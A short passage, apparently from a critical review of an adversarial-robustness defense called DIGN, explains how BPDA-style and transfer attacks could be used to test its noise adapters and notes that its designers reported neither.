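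BPDA is designed for components like DIGN's adapters. The attacker could run the complete system forwards and replace each adapter with the network's ordinary activation function on the backward pass. Without the adapters, gradients from different noise draws agree fairly well, so averaging them should work again. The attacker could also build the perturbation entirely on the original network and transfer it to DIGN. The adapters may have changed the network too much for either attack to succeed, but Ye and colleagues report neither. All of these figures for DIGN come from its designers' own tests.
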